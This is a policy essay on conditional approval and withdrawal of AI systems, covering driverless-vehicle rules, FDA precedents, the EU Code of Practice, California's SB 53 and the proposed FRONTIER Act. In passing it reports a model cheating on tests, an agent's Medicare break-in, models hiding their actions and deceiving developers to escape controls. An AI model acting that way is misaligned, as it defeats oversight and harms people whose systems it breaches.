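International rules for driverless vehicles now combine a safety case with monitoring after release. On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation, UN Regulation No. 185, covers vehicles including cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The forum also adopted a parallel Global Technical Regulation, which matters for countries such as the United States that do not use the UN's vehicle approval system and would have to write the requirements into their own law.

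In March a co-chair of the working group told the forum that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", as GlobalAutoRegs records. A manufacturer has to do several things:

- run a safety management system for the vehicle's whole life, which auditors check
- show that its tests are credible, including any simulations
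- submit a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk
- monitor the vehicles in use and report critical and significant occurrences
- fit equipment that records safety-relevant data.

Monitoring is essential because no affordable test could show before release that a driverless system is as safe as human drivers. American drivers are involved in roughly one death per 100 million miles, so under the 3/n bound it would take about 300 million miles without a death just to show that the system was no worse. The manufacturer therefore has to explain in the safety case why less evidence is enough to start with, and reports from the road then test that explanation. If the manufacturer argued that its cars recognise cyclists in heavy rain, a collision with a cyclist in those conditions bears directly on that claim, and the recorded data can help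 to show why the claim failed.

The approach used for automated driving will be harder to copy for general-purpose AI, which has no agreed outcome to measure. Driving is a single task with visible failures, and automated systems can be compared with human drivers.

There is no evidence yet on how well the new rules work. The working group lists the safety case and in-service monitoring among the existing provisions that need amendment or improvement, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the regulations in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but called them the beginning of a framework and warned against treating them as definitive proof that the technology is safe. A real test will come when a manufacturer's reports contradict its safety case and an authority has to decide whether the vehicles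 may stay on the road.

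## How conditional approvals are understood and withdrawn

An authority that ordered a maker's driverless cars off the road would be relying on an argument that all five legal designs share, from expiry dates to safety cases:

1. The test result held only under certain conditions.
2. Some of those conditions will eventually fail.
3. Somebody will notice.
4. The law attaches a consequence, such as a new test or the end of the approval.
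5. Somebody can carry out that consequence.

If any of these premises is false, the approval is conditional only on paper.

### The weakest premise

Nobody yet knows which test conditions an approval can safely leave out. Listing every condition would make the important ones hard to find, and a sceptic could argue that most of them don't matter, since regulators sensibly apply drug trial results to patients and hospitals outside the trial. But a single added line in the prompt sharply reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating, and few people would have guessed that beforehand.

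If a company replaces its model every few months, as with the newest chatbots, the approval may end with the model before any problem triggers the conditions. This doesn't apply to hiring tools that employers keep for years, or to models that a company changes without renaming.

Regulators and companies have a discouraging record of noticing problems. New York's enforcement agency reportedly missed most of the problems that state auditors found, and OpenAI took weeks to discover its agent's Medicare break-in, even though it had the agent's records. AI products leave fuller records than drugs do, so monitoring could improve, unless models get better at hiding what they do.

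A company that could lose its approval if a problem is found has a reason not to look, so attaching a consequence can make problems less likely to be noticed. That is a reason to keep the first consequence small, but not to omit it. Legislators often attach no consequence at all. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, for example, a serious incident does not reopen the conformity assessment.

Finally, an authority may be unable to carry out the consequence because hospitals need the product, and it cannot do so once the maker has published the model's weights. It usually can when companies run their models themselves. For those models, the weakest premise is that someone will notice when a condition is no longer met.

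### Lapse or revocation

One reason to prefer lapse to revocation is that it is hard to notice when an approval should be withdrawn, and lapse does not depend on anyone noticing. The two also differ in who does the work and who bears the risk.

| | Lapse unless renewed | Permission until revoked |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The holder, before the end date | The authority |
| Burden of proof | The holder must show that the product still meets the standard | The authority must show that it does not |
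| Who pays for delay | The holder and its customers, who may lose a good product | The people whom a bad product harms |
| Who gets the blame | The authority, if a useful product disappears | The authority, if it revokes wrongly; often nobody, if it does nothing |

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin. Suppose a holder seeking renewal must show that the chance its model is unsafe is below 10%, while an authority seeking revocation must show that it is above 50%. Under either rule, a model with a 5% chance of being unsafe stays on the market and one with a 70% chance leaves. A model with a 30% chance leaves if its approval lapses unless renewed, but stays if its approval lasts until revoked. Tests of frontier models often leave experts in that middle range, so the outcome would depend on the burden of proof more often than it does for a well-studied drug.

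Procedure can also slow withdrawal. The US Administrative Procedure Act normally requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before it starts proceedings to revoke the licence, unless the holder broke the rules wilfully or public health or safety requires faster action. A holder that can keep selling during a dispute has little reason to hurry, which is partly why Makena took so long to leave the market.

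If approvals lapse unless renewed, an authority can end a good product's approval just by being slow. The same Act prevents this for continuing activities by keeping the old licence in force until the agency decides, provided the holder applied for renewal in time. This is fair to the holder, but if the agency has a long backlog, permissions never lapse. For AI, the law could allow one extension of fixed length, limited to existing customers.

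When approvals expire by default, it is also easier to see who kept a product in use, because an official has to sign the renewal. The 737 MAX could keep flying after its first crash without anyone renewing its approval. But officials and legislators do not like taking useful products away, and they may extend approvals instead, as the EU did with its old medical device certificates.

The two rules suit different questions. An approval can lapse automatically if the company hasn't submitted this year's test results, because that is easy to check. Deciding whether the results show that the model is dangerous takes judgement, so the company should get a hearing, preferably with the product restricted in the meantime.

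### What people think approval means

Conditions on an approval can also protect people directly, but only if people know that the conditions exist. A patient who knows that an approval rests on limited evidence can ask for a different drug, and a hospital can decline to buy a program that nobody has tested on patients like its own.

Many American adults misunderstand what FDA approval of a drug means. In a randomised trial with 2,944 of them, Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin found that about a quarter wrongly believed the FDA approves only drugs without serious side effects, and more than a third believed it approves only "extremely effective" drugs. Medical Xpress described the trial in *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* (2011).

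Participants chose between two cholesterol drugs. The FDA had approved one because it lowered cholesterol and the other because it reduced heart attacks. Participants also chose between a new heartburn drug and one approved eight years earlier. Some got no explanation, and some got a short one, such as "It takes time to establish the safety of new drugs". Others got an explanation and advice on which drug to ask for.

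The short explanation led more people to choose the cholesterol drug that reduced heart attacks (71%, up from 59%) and the older heartburn drug (53%, up from 34%). Advice produced the same percentages as the explanation alone. The effect is large for a sentence or two of explanation, but the choices were hypothetical, and nearly half of the people who read the heartburn explanation still picked the newer drug.

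A label can also mislead. Since 2012 the FDA has been able to call a drug a "breakthrough" on preliminary evidence that it may be substantially better than existing treatments. Schwartz, Woloshin and two colleagues tested how the word affected people's views of a lung cancer drug that the FDA had approved because it shrank tumours. According to Medical Xpress' *Word 'breakthrough' dramatically affects perceptions of a new drug's effectiveness* (2015), 11% of people rated the drug very or completely effective after reading the facts alone, and 23% did when the description also called it a "breakthrough".

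The same trial tested how to word a condition. With "breakthrough" in the description, 31% of people wrongly believed that the drug had been proven to save lives. This fell to 16% when people read an explanation that continued approval "may be" contingent on further evidence, and to 10% when they read that it "is" contingent. Some of the gap between 16% and 10% could be chance, but a firm condition seems to work at least as well as a hedged one.

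Later experiments have had mixed results. In one by Cherla, the share of people willing to take a new cancer drug fell from 67.4% to 57.3% after they learned of one uncertainty in the evidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public* (2020), Büchter, Betsch and colleagues gave German readers summaries of research on a made-up tinnitus drug. Stating the degree or type of uncertainty did not significantly change how effective readers thought the drug was. People may respond more to a specific gap, such as no proof that a drug extends life, than to a general statement that the evidence is uncertain.

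Patients mostly rely on their doctors to know what a drug's approval means. For *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty* (2026), Forrest, Aggarwal and colleagues interviewed 30 American breast cancer patients. Few knew that drugs could reach the market by different routes, and some assumed that an approved drug must be better than the standard treatment.

Doctors often don't know the FDA's approval standards either. The Petrie-Flom Center's *What Do Doctors Know About FDA Drug Approval Standards* (2016) describes a survey of 692 doctors in which 73% answered at most one of three basic questions correctly. In *Physician-Patient Communication about Novel Drugs and High-Risk Medical Devices*, fewer than half of physicians reported telling patients when an approval rested on a substitute measure, and at least a third did not consider it relevant.

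Where the condition appears also matters. In experiments summarised in FDA's *Completed Research Projects*, few participants clicked a link to risk information when they first saw a short online drug advertisement. They were more likely to recognise a serious risk if the advertisement itself mentioned it. An analysis cited by FDA (2022) found that 27% of consumer websites for drugs with accelerated approval did not disclose that the approval was accelerated, and fewer than half of the disclosures mentioned confirmatory trials.

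AI developers usually describe their test conditions in long technical documents that few buyers will open. An approval could instead put a short statement beside the product's name: "Approved until June 2028 for answering billing questions. Not tested with internet access." Nobody has shown that this would work for AI, and people who buy software for a hospital may read more carefully than people choosing a heartburn drug. Where possible, enforcing the conditions in software would be safer than relying on people to read them. A company that runs its own model can set the service to stop when the approval lapses, or to block any tool that the approval does not cover.

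### An FDA for AI

*An FDA for AI* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether an authority could run such approvals for frontier models. It defines approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator makes a firm test its product before some later step, such as selling it, and uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step. A law that only requires companies to report test results therefore does not count as approval regulation.

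Testing and the veto reinforce each other. Firms follow the regulator's testing rules because they need the results to get approval, and they test more than they otherwise would because the regulator is harder to satisfy than their own managers. A drug company also has a reason to behave well after approval, since most of its future profit depends on products the regulator has not yet seen.

Drug regulation relies on a clear unit, the molecule. Thousands of patients take the same one, so regulators can combine doctors' reports about it. AI has no obvious equivalent, because companies throughout the supply chain can fine-tune a model or build new software around it. A regulator then has to decide which changes create a new product, and whether an incident with one version is evidence about the others. The firm that deploys a model may not be the one that trained it, and may know too little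 about it to test it properly.

Risk is also harder to measure for frontier AI than for drugs. Drug regulators know that medicines can damage the liver, and they have tests and statistics for estimating how often. With frontier AI, experts may be able to name a harm but not estimate its probability, or may not think of it at all. Carpenter and Ezell point out that financial regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 crisis but did not test a severe enough fall in house prices.

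A failed drug normally goes unused, but somebody could steal an unreleased AI model or build a similar one, so a regulator might need to approve training as well as release. Harm from a model can also cross borders, and developers can move to countries with weaker rules, so international agreement on minimum standards is more important for AI than for medicines.

According to the paper, the two greatest obstacles are enforcing the rules and the mismatch between AI evaluation and a system designed for large samples and well-defined risks. Even the FDA has trouble with enforcement. Companies owed 85 studies on drugs it approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed 26.

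Carpenter and Ezell neither endorse approval regulation for AI nor rule it out. They recommend learning from lighter rules, such as registration and incident reporting, and from better tests. American drug law developed this way. A 1906 act let the government remove drugs already on sale, review before sale came in the 1930s, and a requirement to prove effectiveness followed in 1962. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst AI risks may not leave a chance for such gradual learning.

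Two years later, measurement has improved more than the definition of the product. AISI can show in a dozen runs whether a model takes over a particular network, but one model name can still cover several configurations. A conditional approval could define the product as one version in one configuration, but the authority would then have many more approvals to handle.

### Approval before training

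*Certified Safe* (2024) is a detailed proposal for the kind of regime that Carpenter and Ezell approach so cautiously. It adapts the FAA's procedure for certifying aircraft and would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations:

1. Before training, the company forecasts the model's abilities at several stages. It also shows that its safety measures and data centres are adequate. A federal agency must approve the plan.
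2. During training, the company tests saved versions of the model. If the results fall outside the forecast range, it must revise the forecast, and in extreme cases the agency can pause training.
3. Meanwhile, the agency and the company agree on the requirements for release and the experiments that will show whether the model meets them.
4. After training, the company runs the experiments and the agency repeats a sample of them.
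5. If the model passes, the agency issues a "deployment card" stating how the company may use it. Any other deployment is illegal.

Approval before training deals with stolen models in a way that a check before release cannot. The forecasts are also useful, because a company that keeps mispredicting its model's abilities probably doesn't understand the model well enough to vouch for its safety. The deployment card nearly makes test conditions part of the permission.

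But the permission has no end date. *Certified Safe* argues that certificates need no regular renewal because frontier AI advances so quickly. Instead, the company and the agency would periodically test the model with the best current methods, and the agency could suspend or revoke the certificate after an inspection. That is reasonable for a model that its maker retires within a year, but less convincing for one that stays in use longer. Since the tests would take place anyway, the law could let the certificate lapse if the company failed to submit the results.

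The proposal is candid about its problems. It describes five as "deep", meaning that the regime cannot work without much more research or preparation:

- writing a complete list of safety requirements
- showing that a model meets them
- stopping companies from secretly using unapproved models
- keeping the computing threshold useful as algorithms improve
- limiting the burden on American developers.

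*Certified Safe* therefore raises many of the same doubts as Carpenter and Ezell, and its most urgent recommendations are also for better evaluations and clearer requirements. But it argues more confidently than they do that approval regulation is the right goal.

It argues that a regulator with the power to force recalls in effect controls release too, since no company would launch a product that the regulator was about to remove. This holds only if the recall works, and how well it works varies greatly with how people get the model.

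### Switching off a hosted model

Withdrawal is easiest when the company runs the model on its own servers. OpenAI replaced the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in about a day, and most customers lose little if a company restores the previous version.

Confirming that the company has withdrawn the model is harder, because it could keep using the model internally or sell a slightly altered copy under another name. *Certified Safe* recounts how Volkswagen did something comparable by fitting 11 million diesel vehicles with software that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. Regulators learned the truth when an employee disobeyed instructions and told them.

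An order to withdraw a hosted model should therefore cover internal use and versions derived from the model. The company could be required to record which version handled each request, and auditors could send the same prompts to the public service and to a stored copy of the approved model. Large differences between the responses would reveal a swap, but small ones might not. Legal protection for whistleblowers would help expose what these checks miss. Since switching off a hosted model causes relatively little disruption, short approvals that lapse automatically make sense.

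### When hospitals and agencies depend on a model

Suppose hospitals use a program to decide which scans a doctor should read first. After an update, it starts to miss one urgent case in 1,000 that staff would have caught. If the authority switches it off but staff can no longer sort the scans quickly enough by hand, the backlog might delay three urgent cases in 1,000. The authority would then do better to leave the faulty program running while the hospitals prepare to work without it.

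If the hospitals had kept enough trained staff, or a second program, the backlog might have delayed almost nobody, and the authority could have acted at once. The original approval therefore has to require this preparation. The deployment card in *Certified Safe* can include shutdown procedures, and for a model like this, those procedures should cover the customers as well as the maker. Hospitals could practise working without the program once a year, as they do for power cuts.

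The supplier should pay for much of this. Otherwise it gains from being hard to replace, because the more hospitals depend on its model, the less willing an authority will be to withdraw the approval.

An approval that lapsed overnight would be dangerous here. A better rule would end it in stages. The supplier could not take on new customers after the end date, and existing customers would have a fixed period to switch. The authority could ban the riskiest uses immediately and would keep the power to stop all use in an emergency. Each customer would need a named person to receive the order, so that it does not end up in a general inbox as OpenAI's warning about Medicare did.

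### Weights that nobody can recall

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous antifreeze chemical. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists, but more than 100 people had died by the time they recovered the remaining 234 gallons. They could finish the recall because the company had shipped 633 crates and there were no others to find. A model can't be recalled this way once its developer publishes the weights, because anyone can copy them and nobody knows how many copies exist.

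An authority could still order the developer and the main download sites to remove the model, and forbid businesses from using it. This would reduce casual use, but law-abiding users would comply first and criminals would keep their copies.

A simple model shows how much the loss of recall matters. Suppose a model would stay in use for L years. If it is safe, it brings a benefit worth b per year. With probability q it turns out to be dangerous and does harm worth h per year. An authority needs N years to notice the danger and switch off a hosted model, so hosting it is worthwhile when

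(1 − q)bL > qhN.

With published weights the harm continues for all L years, and the condition becomes

(1 − q)b > qh.

If the model would stay in use for two years, the authority needs three months to act, and the harm is twenty times the benefit, hosting is worthwhile as long as the chance of danger is below about 29%. Publishing is worthwhile only below about 5%. The advantage of hosting shrinks as the authority takes longer to act, and disappears if nobody notices the danger or if the first incident does most of the damage.

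Developers therefore have to meet the conditions on published weights before release. Evaluators should test the model after removing its safeguards and fine-tuning it for the dangerous task, because users will be able to do both. *Certified Safe* also recommends testing with whatever methods the planned form of release makes available. A developer could also be required to offer the model as a hosted service first, and publish the weights only after an agreed period of monitoring. That would reveal some unexpected uses while the developer could still stop them.

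After a model's weights are published, the authority could still attach continuing conditions to businesses that build products on the model, because it can inspect and fine those businesses. Carpenter and Ezell discuss approving deployers, but warn that deployers often lack the expertise and information to test a model thoroughly, and that regulators would find them harder to observe when the weights are public. The approach could work for a hospital supplier, but it would not affect someone running the model at home.

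Releasing a model irreversibly also has benefits. Outside researchers can keep studying it after its developer loses interest, and a hospital with its own copy keeps the model if the supplier goes bankrupt or withdraws it. If the model's worst uses would do little harm, these benefits may well justify the release.

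## What frontier AI laws and bills require

No law in the EU or the United States requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before it publishes a model's weights or releases a frontier model in any other form. The rules for frontier models mostly require disclosure. Because they grant no approval that could expire, they can keep test results current only by requiring someone to re-examine the evidence when a condition changes.

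*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes signs of a consensus around safety frameworks, in which developers explain how they assess and reduce severe risks. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws of this kind, and legislators have proposed others in Michigan and Massachusetts. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models goes further. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would add licensed verifiers and a federal power to halt a model. The table shows the bill as introduced in July 2026.

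| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What expires? | No approval; reports on a developer's most capable models need an update every six months, with exceptions | No safety approval; California developers review their frameworks every year | A yearly registration that needs no safety evidence; emergency orders |
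| Which change triggers a new assessment or disclosure? | A material change in the model's abilities, behaviour, tools or use | In California, a new or "substantially modified" model, by the developer's own criteria | A new model, or a significant change in how the developer deploys it |
| What is monitored? | The model after release | In California, risks from the developer's internal use, normally every three months | Compliance with the framework every year; for the largest developers, its adequacy at least every six months |
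| What does an incident set off? | A report within 2 to 15 days, and possibly a new risk assessment | A report within 15 days in California, or 72 hours in New York and Illinois from 2027 | A report within 72 hours; officials may order a new assessment |
| Is an argument required? | Yes, including when it would stop holding | California requires a framework and summaries of risk assessments, but no full safety case | No, but a verifier judges whether the largest developers' precautions are adequate |
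| What happens if a condition fails? | The developer must act, and may have to withdraw the model | In California, fines of up to $1 million per violation | Fines for breaking the rules; a temporary halt if the risk is imminent |

### The EU Code's model reports

The Code, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, while others have to show this some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused.

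The Code's safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has such risk. By the time a company releases one of these models, it must give the Commission's AI Office a model report. The report must describe the model and the tests, and include at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Evaluators must also draw out at least as much of the model's capability as realistic attackers could.

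In the most useful part of the report, the company has to justify why the risks of going ahead are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is close to a short safety case.

The company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code gives five examples:

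- one of the conditions that the company listed has come about
- the model's abilities, tendencies or tools have changed materially, for instance through further training
- the way people use the model or build it into other systems has changed materially
- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one
- new developments cast doubt on the earlier tests, or evaluation methods have improved materially.

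The list covers nearly all the test conditions. The fourth example also fills a gap in Article 73 of the AI Act, which does not require anyone to reopen the original assessment after an incident with a high-risk system. Under the Code, a near miss with one company's model can give another company reason to re-examine a similar model.

If the company itself makes the change, it must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the model. For other triggers, it has a reasonable time to finish them. This requirement probably would not have stopped the sycophantic GPT-4o update, because a company that expects a subtle change has no obvious reason to call it material.

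The Code also requires a company to send an updated report at least every six months for models that are among its most capable on the market. Under the earlier model of renewal, with a one-year half-life, people would rely on an invalid result about 15% of the time with six-monthly updates, compared with 66% with four-year certificates.

However, the company can skip the six-monthly update if a more capable model is due within a month, which saves pointless work, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. It can also skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed since the last report. This last exception removes the deadline where it helps most, because an unchanged model's results can still go out of date. The fifth trigger should then apply, but only if somebody at the company notices the new research and accepts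 that it matters.

A company can sell a model before the AI Office has accepted its model report. The company has committed to act if it concludes that the risks are no longer acceptable, such as by restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The Office can dispute the company's conclusion using the powers it has had since August 2026. Outsiders will find that harder, because the Code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks.

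### What the states require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and Brookings says much of SB 53 writes into law what major companies already claimed to do. A large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish a safety framework and follow it. If it breaks the framework, the state can seek a fine. But the developer writes the framework itself and may weaken it later, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

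Developers must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The law doesn't define a substantial modification, but each large developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to require disclosure. Two companies could therefore make the same change and have different duties, much as New York City employers decide for themselves whether their hiring tools need an audit. Publishing the criteria at least improves on New York City's approach, because outsiders can see them and object.

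SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident leaves out most near misses. Theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can count without any injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so it would probably have been reportable only as deception of this kind.

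According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The clearest difference is their shorter deadline for reporting incidents, which would not have helped OpenAI notice the Medicare breach sooner.

### How the FRONTIER Act defines a change

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that sponsors led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. The bill went to two House committees. An earlier version was part of a broader draft from June, the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that draft with the state laws.

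The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a material risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the bill lists, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill divides developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

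| Tier | Who is in it | What the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report on each new or substantially modified model; incident reports |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | A public framework; a yearly audit and registration; regular reports on risks from internal use |
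| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The bill defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its three examples are letting customers fine-tune the model in a new way, releasing its weights and adding a feature. Listing the release of weights is one of the bill's better ideas, because a general definition could easily miss it.

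But the definition misses retraining that changes a model's behaviour without changing how the developer deploys it, as happened with GPT-4o. The developer would still have to report on the retrained model if it counted as "new", a word the bill doesn't define. The bill's rule on which computation counts towards the 10^26 threshold also uses "substantial modification", but to refer to training, so the phrase seems to have two meanings in the bill.

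The bill's definition, like the AI Act's, is partly circular, since a change counts only if it makes a new risk assessment necessary. The bill gives a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, 180 days to write more precise criteria. Those criteria could count retraining if it moves any safety result by more than a set amount, and treat small changes cumulatively.

Each public report must list the risk assessments and their results, the model's intended use and any general restrictions. The bill doesn't explicitly require reports to state the model's version, its configuration or how much effort went into testing, though regulations on the report format could add these. So a report could include everything on the bill's list and still omit most of the test conditions.

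### Audits and licensed verifiers

The yearly audit checks whether a large developer has followed its own framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. An auditor could find that a developer fully complied with a weak framework, although federal minimum requirements would limit how weak a framework could be.

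For the very large developers, an independent verification organisation must also judge whether the precautions are good enough. It gets access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and must report at least every six months. The precautions meet the standard if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model brings benefits worth $50 billion a year and has a 1% annual chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected loss is $10 billion a year, so on a simple reading the precautions are acceptable. Many people would disagree, especially those who bear the risk and get little of the benefit.

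The bill comes closest to a conditional approval in its rule on outdated findings. If new information, new abilities or changes to a model mean an earlier favourable finding is "no longer valid", the verifier has seven days to tell the Under Secretary and the developer. The developer then has seven days to describe what it will do, and the verifier has another seven to judge whether that is adequate. The Under Secretary should have the developer's plan and the verifier's assessment within about four weeks of the verifier's decision.

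The model can stay on sale throughout. The developer must describe its response and faces a fine if it doesn't. The listed penalties don't cover a response the verifier calls inadequate, and the bill leaves it to regulations to specify when corrective action is compulsory. If the verifier thinks a catastrophic risk is imminent, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

The Under Secretary may also reopen a finding by ordering an extra assessment after a critical safety incident or a substantial modification. Unlike SB 53, the bill counts loss of control and unauthorised access to the weights as incidents even if no one is injured, so it would probably have covered more of the 2026 break-ins. But it doesn't define "loss of control", and companies would have reason to read the phrase narrowly.

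Verifiers need a federal licence. An applicant must submit its methods and explain how they will keep pace with the technology. The Under Secretary must take the licence away after making any of several findings, including that:

- the verifier is no longer independent of the AI industry
- it hasn't followed its plan, in a way that materially impairs its work
- models it verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the failure and the developer ignored its advice
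- advances in technology have made its methods obsolete.

The last ground for revocation is unusual but sensible, because a verifier whose tests were good in January may be using weak ones by December, and with a permanent licence it would keep producing reassuring reports. The bill sets no end date for licences, so a verifier with obsolete methods keeps its licence until it is revoked. The bill also doesn't say what happens to findings that rested on those methods, although the Under Secretary could order a new assessment to check them.

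Revoking a verifier's licence could be awkward because very large developers must have a licensed verifier, and there may be only a few. Revoking one licence could leave several of the biggest companies without an assessor. Similar pressure led the EU to extend its old medical device certificates. Fixed licence periods, with renewals staggered across verifiers, would make these decisions more routine.

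The developer chooses and hires its verifier, which may go easy on the developer to keep the contract. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic losses, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. The main pressure on verifiers to be careful therefore has to come from the risk of losing their licence. That risk may encourage them to list every weakness they can think of, since a recorded warning protects them later, and a regulator who receives 40 warnings may not know which one matters.

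The scheme would also start slowly. The licensing rules are due 180 days after the bill becomes law. Developers then have up to a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier, which has up to six months to report. Even if the department issued a licence on the day it finished the rules, the first report might not arrive for two years.

### Emergency orders that lapse

Under section 8, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary view of the risk, for at most 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and end after 90 days. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, each time with a new finding based on current facts.

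Because orders under this bill expire, the Secretary would need the provisional order, a final order and three renewals, with four written findings in all, to keep a dangerous model off the market for a year. A developer needs no such findings to keep a model on sale, because release requires no approval that could lapse. The developer's yearly registration comes closest to an expiring permission, since a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model without it. But the registration records only names, addresses and owners, so renewing it gives the government no new evidence about safety.

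The Secretary is a political appointee, and a provisional emergency order can take effect before the company has had a hearing. Courts could not review the order until it became final, except on constitutional claims. An official with a grudge against a company could do a lot of damage, and putting an end date on the emergency powers limits it. The Secretary must also lift an order once the company meets the conditions stated in it.

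But that last duty already gives the company a way out of the order, which weakens the case for ending a final order automatically. The Secretary might let an order lapse because the department was understaffed or under pressure, even if the model was still as dangerous. It would be better to keep the short limit on provisional orders but let a final order stand until the developer shows that it has fixed the problem, with a right to regular review. The FAA's airworthiness directives work roughly like this, since an aircraft must comply with a directive until the agency changes or withdraws it.

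Other parts of section 8 are well designed. An order can apply to one use, one group of customers or one configuration, and the Secretary can define it by "the presence or absence of specified facts", such as safeguards. For example, an order could ban a model with its cyber safeguards off but allow it with them on, which would make the test conditions part of the restriction. Unless the Secretary says otherwise, the order also covers fine-tuned copies and later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. That makes it harder for a company to comply by switching off one model and selling a closely related one. Breaking an order can cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations can lead to prison.

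The threshold for an order may be lower than "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is present or impending, and a catastrophic risk only has to be foreseeable and material. The Secretary would not need to show that a disaster was likely. In a hearing, though, the Secretary bears the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order, so weak evidence would still tend to favour the developer.

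### Models below the computing threshold

All of this applies only if training the model took more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. California uses the same threshold. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used less, including some that advanced the frontier.

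If Kaplan counted the same way the bill does, most of those models would not legally be frontier models. Anthropic would not have to publish a report when it released them or file an incident report if it lost control of one, and the Secretary could not suspend them under section 8. Anthropic would probably still be a frontier developer, because one model above the threshold is enough. Its framework and its verifier's work would then have to cover that model, but the bill would not clearly require them to cover the others.

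The bill makes this hard to correct. It requires the Under Secretary to set the threshold that best captures models presenting catastrophic risk, taking account of better algorithms. But it only allows the Under Secretary to raise the threshold, and better algorithms are a reason to lower it. If training became five times as efficient each year, a developer could match this year's 10^26-operation model with 2 × 10^25 operations next year and 4 × 10^24 the year after, which is below even the EU's lower threshold.

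EU law is more flexible. The Commission can change its 10^25 threshold and can designate a model below it as having systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be covered from the start in Europe but not in the United States.

A computing threshold does let a developer work out before training whether the law will apply, which a test of abilities can't do, and small companies that will never come near the threshold can ignore the law. However, outsiders can't easily tell whether a model is above it. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Claude's training computation had usually been too high, and the bill does not list computation among the things a developer must disclose. A low computing threshold could work as a first filter, with an evaluation of abilities deciding which duties apply. The law could also cover any model that performs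 about as well as one already covered, so that a more efficient successor would still be covered.

### Disclosure first

The main argument for disclosure laws is that nobody yet knows enough to write better ones. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. If a law made today's best evaluation the legal test, companies could still be passing it a few years later when it was obsolete, whereas a disclosure law at least lets the tests improve.

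Ziosi and colleagues make a more demanding version of the argument. Acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own precautions and disclose their reasons, and the government gets some means of checking. Ziosi and colleagues don't think the law is enough. They say California needs stronger evaluation capacity and fuller incident reports, and must prepare for AI that automates AI research. Some contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives incident reports, so they know the subject well, but not all of them are outsiders.

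The argument is persuasive about the choice of tests, but less so about what should follow when a test result stops being valid. A legislature doesn't need to know which evaluation is best to require companies to act on their own published conditions. The EU Code tries to do roughly this. Evidence also accumulates only if the disclosures are comparable. If every developer chooses its own criteria for a substantial modification and doesn't report how much effort it put into testing, ten years of reports may provide little evidence.

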